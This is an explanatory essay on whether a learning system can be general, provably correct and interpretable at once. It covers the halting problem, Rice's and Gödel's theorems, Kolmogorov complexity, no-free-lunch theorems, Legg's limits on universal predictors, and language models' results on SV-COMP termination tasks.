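# Can a learning system be general, guaranteed correct and interpretable at once? Impossibility results and trade-offs

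## What would it mean for a system to be general, correct and interpretable?

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. People who build, buy or regulate such systems tend to want them to handle a wide range of tasks, give right answers, and let people understand how they reach those answers. Since the 1930s, logicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about what no mechanical procedure can do. Researchers now use the same techniques to argue that no learning system can be general, correct and interpretable at once, at least on the strictest reading of each term. Each term has several readings, however, and a proof that uses one reading may not apply to another.

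One narrow job for a system is to read the text of a computer program and answer whether the program finishes on every input or can run forever. The answer matters because an endless loop can freeze a machine or use up its memory. Hand-built tools have done this job for years and compete annually in SV-COMP, the Competition on Software Verification. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest edition. Large language models can do the job too. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from the competition's 2025 edition, and the best two, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored close to the best hand-built tools.

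Is such a checker general, correct and interpretable? That depends on how far up three separate ladders one wants it to climb.

### General: every program, every program a person can judge, or most programs people write

In the strictest sense, a general checker handles every possible program, which is an infinite class. A system that does more than check programs would have to handle every computable task, meaning every task that some program can do. Only a system that is general in this strict sense should be called "universal".

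A weaker standard of generality compares the system with a person. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system human-level if it can solve every task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. "Can solve" is lenient, since it means with any probability above zero, even one in a trillion. But the definition is also strict, because it applies to every such instance. A checker that beats every programmer at judging whether programs finish, across a billion programs, still fails if there is one program that a human can easily prove to finish and on which the checker never gives an answer.

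Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something weaker than that. Morris and colleagues, whom Panigrahy and Sharan quote, reserve their highest level of AGI for systems "outperforming 100% of humans" on a "wide range of non-physical tasks". A system could meet that demanding standard and still fail at some tasks, because a wide range doesn't include every task and a system can outperform people overall without doing so on each one. The equivalent for the checker is a good record on the programs that people actually write.

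### Correct: always right, right or silent, usually right, calibrated

The strictest checker gives the right answer on every program and never declines to answer. If someone has proved this, the checker is guaranteed correct relative to its specification, the exact statement of what counts as correct behaviour. This checker's specification is easy to write down. It must answer "always finishes" exactly when the program always finishes. Nobody has such a specification for most of what people ask a language model to do.

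The usual first step in relaxing these requirements is to let the system answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan call a system accurate if each of its answers is either correct or an abstention. If the system is randomized, this must hold for every answer it has a nonzero probability of giving. A system that always answers "don't know" is accurate by this definition, so accuracy is useful only when combined with some generality.

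SV-COMP quantifies this trade-off in its scoring rules, which Beyer and Strejček describe. A tool gains 2 points for correctly reporting that a program has the desired property and 1 for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for passing a faulty program, and scores 0 for abstaining. Suppose a tool is right with probability *p* when it answers "always finishes". Its average gain is 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds 16/17, or about 94%. The break-even point for "can run forever" is the same. In SV-COMP's (2026) termination results, which cover 2,146 programs, the winning tool, PROTON, scored 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points. Graves-CPA scored −994, less than the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on every program.

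Language models do not abstain much unless made to. Sultan and colleagues drew ten answers per program from the same model. Ignoring any "unknown", they kept the answer if the rest agreed and otherwise recorded "unknown". For Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker models in the comparison, this raised the score from 225 to 2,895 and the share of "unknown" from 2% to 23%. GPT-5's answers conflicted on only 3% of the programs. Requiring agreement makes errors rarer, but it doesn't make a model accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, because all ten answers can share a mistake.

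A weaker guarantee is that the system is right with high probability, and what this means depends on where the probability comes from. If it comes from the system's own random choices, the guarantee still covers every program. If it comes from how the programs are chosen, the system can fail badly on some rare kind of program and still meet the guarantee on average, so someone who has to run one of those programs can't rely on it.

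Calibration is a still weaker requirement. A calibrated checker outputs the probability that a program will finish, and about 90% of the programs to which it assigns 90% do so. Panigrahy and Sharan treat calibration as a relaxation of accuracy. It has the same weakness as free abstention. Of the 2,146 termination tasks in the 2026 competition, 1,346 were programs that always finish, so a forecaster who assigned 63% to every task would be well calibrated but of no use to a programmer with a particular program to check.

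None of these levels depends on what anyone knows. A checker may be accurate even if nobody can prove it, and people may rely on a checker that is wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore define trust separately from accuracy. A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes it is accurate, whether because of a proof, testing or both. Their theorem that an accurate and trusted system must fall short of human reasoning depends on this distinction.

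### Interpretable: the whole system, one answer, or the parts

Strict interpretability requires a description of the checker that is short enough for a person to read and completely faithful, so that the reader could use it to work out every answer the checker would give. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) formalizes this by treating the system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates it. The error of *g* is how far it differs from *f*, measured either at the worst input or on average over the inputs that come up in practice. A completely faithful explanation has zero error at the worst input. An explanation with a small average error may still be badly wrong on the very inputs for which somebody needs it.

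A more modest goal is a local explanation, which accounts for a single answer or for the system's behaviour near a single input. Termination has unusually good local explanations. If a loop subtracts 1 from a positive whole number *x* on each pass and stops at zero, it must end because *x* keeps falling and cannot skip zero. For a program that can run forever, SV-COMP requires a witness, a small diagram of program states that contains a cycle, and a separate tool checks whether the program can actually follow that cycle. The organisers want such evidence to be much easier to check than the original problem was to solve. Beyer and Strejček report that they therefore cut the time allowed for checking a proof of correctness from fifteen minutes to five.

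The language models often answered correctly without giving a valid witness. Sultan and colleagues found that when GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, it gave a valid witness in 41.4% of cases, compared with 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the failures were correctly formatted but wrong in content. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The researchers also tried a simpler kind of explanation, a logical formula describing the inputs that make the program loop forever, which they consider easier to interpret than a diagram of states.

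A valid witness explains the answer but not the system that produced it. Anyone can use the witness to confirm that the program loops without knowing how the language model arrived at it. For many purposes that is enough, because the witness shows that this particular answer is correct.

The lowest level of interpretability requires only that a person can inspect the system's parts. PROTON has separate components for reading the program, preparing its inputs and managing the other tools it calls, and an engineer can inspect each of them. An engineer can also inspect a language model's billions of numerical weights, but almost none of them has an evident meaning. Even when each part makes sense on its own, understanding the parts may not be enough to predict what they do together.

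### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program *P* and input *x*, whether *P* finishes ("halts") on *x*. His proof is a diagonal argument, which builds an object designed to make a given system's output about it wrong.

If someone had a program *H* that always finished and correctly determined whether any program halts on a given input, they could use it to write another program *D*. *D* takes the text of any program *P* and runs *H* to find out whether *P* halts when its input is its own text. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* enters an endless loop, and if *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops. Now consider what happens when *D* runs on its own text. If *D* halts, *H* must have output "runs forever", and if *D* runs forever, *H* must have output "halts". *H* is wrong in both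 cases, so no such *H* exists. Logicians call a yes-or-no question of this kind undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for all instances.

The checker from the start of this section has to decide whether a program finishes on *every* input, which is a slightly different question but no easier. Given *P* and *x*, one can write a program that ignores its own input and runs *P* on *x*. The new program finishes on every input if and only if *P* halts on *x*, so a perfect checker could also be used to decide whether *P* halts on *x*.

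Abstention removes the contradiction. If *H* can answer "don't know", and *D* stops whenever *H* gives that answer about it, then *H* can abstain on *D* without making a mistake. But an accurate *H* has to abstain on *D*, even though *D* stops.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the halting result to nearly every other question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "yes". Given *P* and *x*, we can write a program that runs *P* on *x*, discards anything *P* prints, and then prints "yes". This program prints "yes" if and only if *P* halts on *x*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any semantic property that some programs have and some lack. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, so the number of lines in a program, which is easy to check, is not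 one. Sultan and colleagues mention memory safety and the equivalence of two programs among the practical properties that no checker can always decide.

### What "no algorithm works for all programs" leaves open

Turing proved that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. It doesn't follow from this or related theorems that nobody can verify programs, though people often think it does. For each program, there is trivially an algorithm that gives the right answer, because either the one that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "runs forever" is correct. For any finite list of programs, a table of the correct answers is enough, and the hard part is working out those answers.

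The Busy Beaver value *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with *n* internal states and two symbols can take, starting from an empty tape, before it halts. No algorithm computes *S* for all *n*, because anyone who knew *S*(*n*) could tell whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for that many steps and seeing whether it had stopped. Individual values can still be proved. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of *S*(5), but a large collaboration of mostly amateur researchers recently proved that it is 47,176,870 in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025).

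To settle the five-state case, the collaboration had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. It relied mostly on deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) defines these as programs that take a machine and output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Each decider specialises in a particular kind of endless behaviour, and a machine that one could not settle went on to the next. Thirteen machines that no decider could settle needed individual proofs. Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, has verified every step of a formal version of the whole argument. All the five-state machines therefore have a proved answer, even though there is no universal decider. The collaboration has already found some six-state machines whose behaviour looks like a hard mathematical problem in its own right.

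The same fact constrains practical termination tools. The abstract of *Termination Analysis without the Tears*, a programming languages conference paper, divides existing algorithms into those with strong guarantees in limited circumstances and those that apply widely but have weak guarantees. The paper is about the space between the two.

### Gödel's two incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published five years before Turing's theorem, concern proofs rather than algorithms. A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules of proof, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. The standard example is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is strong enough for most of ordinary mathematics. Gödel's first theorem, in its modern form, is that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could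 list, then there is some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute. His own example amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system", and he constructed it with another diagonal argument.

The halting problem shows why there must be gaps. Suppose a consistent system could prove every true statement of the form "program *P* never halts on input *x*". Then we could decide whether *P* halts on *x* by alternating between running *P* for another step and checking another batch of possible proofs. Eventually either *P* would stop or we would find a proof that it never does. That proof would be reliable, because if *P* did halt, the system could also prove this by writing out the run, and so would be inconsistent. But no algorithm can decide halting for every program and input, so there must be some program that runs forever on some input without the system being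 able to prove it.

The second theorem shows that one truth a consistent system of this kind cannot prove is its own consistency. Busy Beaver research provides a concrete example. Programmers have built a Turing machine with 748 states that checks the proofs of ZF one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, and ZF cannot prove that it never halts. ZF therefore cannot settle the value of *S*(748), as Blanchard and colleagues explain in their paper on the fifth Busy Beaver value. A machine with only 432 states has been claimed but not yet verified.

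So there is a specific program whose behavior ZF cannot prove, which is a stronger limit than the halting problem gives. The limit applies only to ZF. Adding "ZF is consistent" as an axiom makes the proof immediate, but the enlarged system cannot prove the corresponding statement about itself.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Arguments about interpretability need a measure of simplicity. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. The digits "01" repeated a million times fill two million characters, but `print("01"*1000000)` produces them in nineteen characters of Python, or 152 bits at eight bits a character. If you toss a coin a million times and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the record is half as long, but almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits will reproduce it.

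This follows from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits. Since each program produces at most one string, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. Rao's limits on short explanations build on the same count. If "interpretable" means having a program of at most *k* bits, then at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions are interpretable, however many functions there are to explain.

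Switching from one programming language to another changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for all objects, because a program in one language can simulate the other. A more serious drawback is that no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, a contradiction. In practice, one can show that an object is simple by exhibiting a short program for it, but it is much harder to show that a particular object is complex.

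A short description may be necessary for interpretability in the strict sense, but it clearly isn't sufficient. Rao identifies Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand a function. Five-state Turing machines fit that idea poorly. A table of ten entries, which fits on one line, describes each machine completely. Yet one of them, Skelet #1, runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern, and the Coq proof that another, Skelet #17, never halts is almost 7,000 lines long. Blanchard and colleagues' account of these machines suggests that a reader may have a complete, short description of a system and still be unable to predict what it will do.

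### A family of results

No single accepted theorem rules out a system that is general, correct and interpretable. There are several related results, but they use the three words differently or leave one out. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning are incompatible, but their result does not include interpretability. Rao proves the incompatibility of unrestricted capability, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error. Error here means error in the explanation, so a system that is wrong about everything could still have a flawless explanation. A recent conjecture proposes a trade-off between the certainty of a system's answers and the scope of what it handles. These claims cannot simply be combined, because a system that falls outside one definition of "correct" may fall within another.

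A survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy sorts impossibility results in AI into five categories, according to the mechanism behind each. Deduction covers the limits of proof and computation, including the work of Gödel, Turing and Rice. Indistinguishability covers cases in which an observer cannot tell apart two situations that call for different responses. Induction covers the limits on what finite data can establish about unseen cases. Trade-offs are conflicts between two good things that cannot both be maximized. Intractability covers problems whose solutions exist but would take too much time or memory to find. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem fits under deduction, and Rao's fits under trade-offs, though its counting argument is closer to Turing's work than that label suggests.

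Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems apply less widely than their titles suggest, because they are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions. They also concluded that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is true of a method that must certify every possible system. For a particular system and specification, the theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel don't settle in advance whether a proof exists, so someone has to look for one.

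## Can one learner succeed at every problem, and how complex must it be?

A system that learns from examples must guess about cases it has never seen, whereas a program that checks other programs can read everything it has to judge. Learning systems therefore face a further limit, unrelated to halting. The best-known statement of this limit is David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "no cat").

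### Eight ways to label three inputs

Suppose there are only three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. A learning method sees the correct labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. The table shows the guesses of a method that picks the label A and B share, or 0 if they differ.

| True labels of A, B, C | Guess for C | Result |
|---|---|---|
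| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | right |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | wrong |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | right |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | wrong |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | right |

The method is right for four of the eight labellings, and so is every other method. Once the labels of A and B are fixed, two labellings remain, one where C is labelled 0 and one where it is labelled 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Even a method that always guesses the opposite of the majority scores 50%.

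*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) contains a general proof that is just as short. If all labellings are equally likely and there are *k* labels, an unseen input has each label with probability 1/*k*, whatever the training data were. Every method therefore gets (*k* − 1)/*k* of the unseen inputs wrong on average, which is 90% if there are ten labels. This error rate excludes the training inputs. Over all three inputs in the example, a method that remembers A and B averages 2.5 right answers, and one that tosses a coin each time averages 1.5.

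In cross-validation, a common way to choose between learning methods, researchers hold back some of the training data, train each method on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the held-back data. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, under these theorems, keeping the worst method instead would do just as well on unseen inputs, averaged over all labellings.

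Letting the learner abstain doesn't help much. Both labels for C fit the data, so a method that is accurate on all eight labellings has to answer "don't know" for C every time. An accurate learner that assumes nothing about the labelling has to abstain on every unseen input, whereas an accurate program checker has to abstain only on some programs.

### What the average assumes

Nobody faces all labellings equally often. Averaging over them uniformly amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a green sky tomorrow would then be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

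Wolpert uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. He concludes from it that a method that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing by the same total amount on the others. Anyone who prefers one method therefore has to assume something about which problems will come up. In his view, the fact that real problems are not a uniform mixture isn't enough to justify the preference, because a non-uniform mixture could just as well favour a different method.

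In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reply that Wolpert has given no good reason to assign probabilities to learning problems, let alone equal ones. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on averaging over problems. For every method that relies only on the data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does well. For instance, if the true labels are 0, 0, 1, the majority method fails, while a method that always guesses 1 succeeds. This weaker claim rules out a universal learner, but it doesn't imply that all learners are equally good.

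In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use Kolmogorov complexity to measure how much real problems differ from random ones. A classifier that predicts labels well also compresses them, since one can store the classifier and a list of corrections instead of the labels. Random labels don't compress. A 10,000-bit classifier can almost never shorten a list of a million random binary labels by more than about 10,000 bits, so it does barely better than a coin flip, even on the data it was trained on. A short classifier that does much better than a coin flip is therefore evidence that the labels aren't random. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues compressed the labels of most of their tabular datasets, and of two standard image collections, to well below the length that random labels would need.

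They also argue that neural networks have a general preference for simple patterns. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, yet the network still predicted the labels well. In another, they gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is *i* × (*i* + 2) for *i* = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random weights, produced simple sequences far more often than complicated ones, so some of the preference must come from the network's design rather than its training.

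These models are old, but their age hardly matters to whether one kind of learner can suit many kinds of data. There is good evidence that it can for the datasets tested. This evidence doesn't refute Wolpert's theorem. Wolpert makes the same point about an earlier version of the argument, which he says only assumes a mixture of problems that favours short programs. He is right about the logic, but people can test the assumption that the data we meet tend to have short descriptions, and it has done well so far.

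A preference for simplicity also has limits. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if short programs generate the problems, some method does better than 50% on average, but they call the result "extremely weak" because the improvement may be tiny. How well a learner does also depends heavily on which examples it sees. Suppose each of the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111 is labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight, all labelled 0, will probably choose the simplest rule that fits, "always 0", and get the other eight wrong.

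### Does the theorem favour specialists?

Some researchers still use no free lunch to argue against general systems. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose that the field replace AGI as its goal with systems that quickly learn to exceed humans at particular useful tasks. They cite the 1997 version of the theorem, which concerns searching for the best value of a function. They also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it on those. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

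Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of any of these, and that humans feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

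The answer is fair up to a point, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour specialists, because a specialist also scores 50% when averaged over all problems. The case for specialists therefore rests on the finite-resources argument, which counts against a system that covers every computable task but not against one that covers a wide range. That argument also assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help if the tasks have a common structure, and they count a single model that routes each query to specialised parts of itself as a form of specialisation. Given that, it is unclear why one system couldn't both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry, the combination they warn against.

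They go further and call Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI, which only requires doing well on a wide range of tasks, infeasible with finite resources. The theorem does not support this. As Grigoryan (2026) explains in his lecture notes, *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, AGI would have to do well on the problems agents actually face, which are not a uniform sample of all possible labellings.

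A general learner can also contain specialists and choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues imagine someone who trains 100 million different models and picks one by testing them all on the same 20,000 held-back examples. One might expect the winner to have won by luck. But a standard bound on the gap between its measured error and its true error is

√((ln 100,000,000 + ln 100) / (2 × 20,000)) ≈ 0.024,

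so with 99% probability the true error is at most about 2.4 percentage points higher than the measured one. (The paper gives the looser figure of 3.4.) The bound holds only if future examples come from the same source as the held-back ones. Still, it suggests that picking the right specialist need not be a job for a human.

### Solomonoff induction, a universal method that no computer can run

If real data tend to have short descriptions, it makes sense to build a learner that favors short descriptions. Ray Solomonoff did this in 1964 for predicting the next bit of a sequence. His method, now known as Solomonoff induction, considers every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far. It gives a program *L* bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of these programs.

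The method learns every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that some program generates. That program's weight never changes, however small it is. Any other program is excluded from the vote once it outputs a wrong bit, and the total weight of the programs that will err but haven't yet shrinks towards zero. Eventually that total falls below the weight of the correct program, so the vote makes only finitely many mistakes.

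The method is incomputable. Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and no algorithm can always identify them, so no computer can finish counting the programs' votes. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) asks whether another method could be nearly as general and still run on a computer. He proves that any such method must be complex, and that beyond a certain level of complexity, nobody can prove that it works.

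### Every predictor has a sequence that defeats it

Legg's predictors are programs that take any finite string of bits and always halt and output one bit, the guess for what comes next. A predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. This standard is lenient because the predictor may use as much time and memory as it needs and make any finite number of mistakes first, and nobody has to know when it has made its last one.

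Even so, another diagonal argument shows that no predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given a predictor *p*, we can build a sequence whose first bit is the opposite of what *p* guesses when run on the empty string. Each later bit is the opposite of what *p* guesses when run on the bits so far. The sequence is computable because these instructions are a program for it, and *p* gets every bit wrong.

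Suppose, for example, that *p* guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 in a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Now 1 is ahead, so *p* guesses 1 and the next bit is 0. That makes a tie, so *p* guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence that defeats this predictor is 101010…, a simple pattern that is easy to continue.

The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor *p* plus a few lines that flip each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

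Hilary Putnam had used a similar construction decades earlier to argue that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine", as Belot (2020) recounts in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*. For any machine, another can learn everything the first can and more. One way to build the better machine is to pair the old predictor with a second that handles some new sequences, and to switch between them after every mistake. If either predictor can learn the sequence, the switching eventually stops. But the combined machine has its own contrary sequence, so repeating the process never produces a best machine.

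Relaxing the standard in any of three ways still does not let a single predictor cover every sequence. If the predictor guesses randomly, one can always choose the bit it is less likely to guess, and Legg notes that its success rate is then no better than a coin flip's. Allowing endless mistakes as long as they become rarer does not help either, because *p* is wrong about every bit of its contrary sequence. A predictor that sometimes outputs "don't know" also fails, because the contrary sequence can continue with any bit at that point and still make every real answer wrong.

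One relaxation that does work is to allow programs that may run forever on some inputs without giving an answer. Belot reports a result by Karlis Podnieks that a single program of this kind predicts every computable sequence with a success rate that approaches 100%. The diagonal argument fails here because it has to reverse each prediction, and the program may never give one. This is a poor form of abstention for users, who have no general way to tell whether a prediction is late or will never come.

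### A predictor must be about as complex as what it can learn

No predictor can learn every computable sequence, so Legg asks what it takes to learn all the simple ones. A predictor has power *n* if it can learn every sequence that a program of at most *n* bits generates.

A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if a billion random bits come first. Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is much harder. Suppose a predictor *p* has power *n*, meaning that it can learn every sequence of complexity at most *n*. It fails to learn its contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. But the contrary sequence's complexity is at most that of *p* plus a constant, so the complexity of *p* is at least *n* minus a constant. The constant depends on the programming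 language but not on *n* or *p*.

Predictors of nearly the minimum size do exist. Some programs of at most *n* bits generate endless sequences, while the rest stop or get stuck. A predictor can store *h*, the number that generate endless sequences. To predict bit *k* + 1, it runs all programs of at most *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have each produced *k* + 1 bits. It then looks for one whose first *k* bits match the data and uses that program's next bit as the prediction. For small *k*, some of these *h* programs may later stop or get stuck. Once *k* is large enough, only programs that generate endless sequences get that far, and any that match the data generate the right sequence.

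For *n* = 1,000,000, storing *h* takes about 1,000,041 bits, and the instructions add a constant. So the smallest predictor of power 1,000,000 is about a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes, give or take the constants. That is small by current standards. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. However, being large enough doesn't guarantee that a predictor has that power, and there is no reason to think GPT-3 does.

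The number *h* can't have a description much shorter than its digits. If a program far shorter than *n* bits could compute it, that program and the instructions together would form a predictor too simple to have power *n*. So for large *n*, the predictor exists, but nobody has a practical way to find it.

### Why nobody can prove that a predictor is this powerful

Legg then shows that for any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "predictor *p* has power *n*", there is a threshold *m* such that the system proves no such statement with *n* above *m*, although infinitely many of them are true. The argument resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

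For *n* = 1,000,000, a program can generate all the proofs of the formal system one after another and check whether each ends in "*p* has power 1,000,000" for some specific *p*. If it finds such a proof, it prints *p* and stops. The program needs a description of the axioms and rules, code for going through the proofs, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 30 bits in the encoding that Legg uses. Suppose the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits.

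Suppose the search succeeds. The 10,030-bit program has then printed *p*, so the complexity of *p* is at most 10,030 bits. But a predictor of power 1,000,000 must have a complexity of about a million bits, so *p* is far too simple to have the power that the system proved it has.

If the system is consistent and strong enough to formalize the argument so far, it cannot have falsely proved that *p* has power 1,000,000. If it had, it could also check the run of the search program, construct the contrary sequence for *p*, and prove that *p* does not have that power, which would contradict the first proof. So the search never succeeds, and no such proof exists.

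The contradiction holds for every sufficiently large *n*, because the minimum size of the predictor grows in step with *n*, while the search program grows only by the few bits needed to write the larger number. Legg puts the threshold "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, though he doesn't show the calculation. At *n* = 1,000,000, the conclusion would still hold even if his estimate were several hundred times too low.

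Legg can prove that powerful predictors exist even though nobody can prove that any particular one is powerful. His existence proof gives a recipe for a predictor but leaves one value, *h*, unspecified. There are fewer than 2¹ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰¹ possible values, and one of them is correct, but the formal system cannot prove which. Adding the correct value of *h* as an axiom would solve the problem for this *n*. The axioms would then take a million bits to describe, so the search program would no longer be short enough to cause a contradiction.

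Legg concludes that it is impossible to find such algorithms "using mathematics". That is a little too strong, because the theorem limits what can be proved, and somebody could have a general predictor without being able to prove that it is general.

### Only very slow sequences need complex predictors

Another of Legg's results suggests that this matters very little for data that a real system might meet. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the *n*th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large *n*. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of at most *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards those whose output doesn't match the data or doesn't reach the next bit, then predicts using the alphabetically first program that remains. Eventually, that program is one that generates the sequence.

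A sequence that needs a complex predictor must therefore be extremely slow to compute. Any program that generates it must take at least 2ⁿ steps to compute the *n*th bit, for infinitely many values of *n*. When *n* is 100, 2ⁿ steps is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years. Legg describes such sequences as practically impossible to compute, and it's hard to see how anyone would come across one or need to predict it.

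So a predictor short enough to describe in a paragraph can handle an infinite class of sequences, including every one that anybody could plausibly meet. Legg proves that it eventually stops making mistakes on each of them. But nobody could run it, because at the hundredth bit it would try about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all.

A good cipher, for example, quickly generates a stream of bits from a short program and a short key, so Legg's fixed predictor would eventually learn the stream. But nobody knows a practical way to learn it, and the cipher's security depends on that. Low complexity is therefore not enough to make data learnable with a reasonable amount of computation.

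Current networks are less general so that they can run faster. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, spend a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they cannot run many short algorithms that would generalise well. Legg accepts that a more realistic theory would have to limit both the sequences and the predictor's resources, and consider how fast the predictor learns. He expects the analysis to be much harder.

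### What a complex predictor can still offer

Legg infers from his results that very general predictors will be so hard to analyse that developing them must become mainly experimental, as much of machine learning has. But this inference also needs an argument that long programs are hard to understand. A million bits is 125,000 characters, or about 20,000 words of English, which a person can read in an afternoon. A program of that length with well-named parts and clear connections between them might be easier to follow than a page of tangled code.

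Legg's predictor of power *n* consists of a set of instructions and a single number, *h*. The instructions fit in a paragraph, and it is easy to see why they work. But the digits of *h* look random and mean nothing to a reader, so someone could understand the method completely and still be unable to tell whether a given copy contains the right number.

The complexity also doesn't have to come from a human designer. According to Goldblum and colleagues, 280 characters of code are enough to specify a computer vision model that performs nearly as well as the best. After training, most of the information in such a model comes from its data and the random numbers that set its starting weights. Legg's theorem applies to the trained predictor, including everything it has absorbed before the sequence begins, not to the code that trained it. A simple training program can therefore produce a complex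 predictor, provided the training data are complex. If a short program could generate all the data and the starting weights, the trained model would also have a short description, and its contrary sequence would be simple.

Weaker guarantees also survive. Legg's theorem rules out proofs that a predictor will eventually master every sequence up to some high complexity, whereas learning theory mostly deals in statements about average error on data from one source. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound of this kind. Suppose a classifier has a compressed length of *K* bits and its training set contains *N* examples drawn independently from the same source as the future ones. Then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, its true error exceeds its training error by no more than

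√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*).

With 10,000 bits, a million examples and *δ* = 1%, the difference is at most about 5.9 percentage points. The bound makes no assumption about the correct labelling. It also gets tighter as the classifier's description gets shorter, so simplicity strengthens the provable guarantee here. For the network trained on tables presented as images, the bound was close to the measured error.

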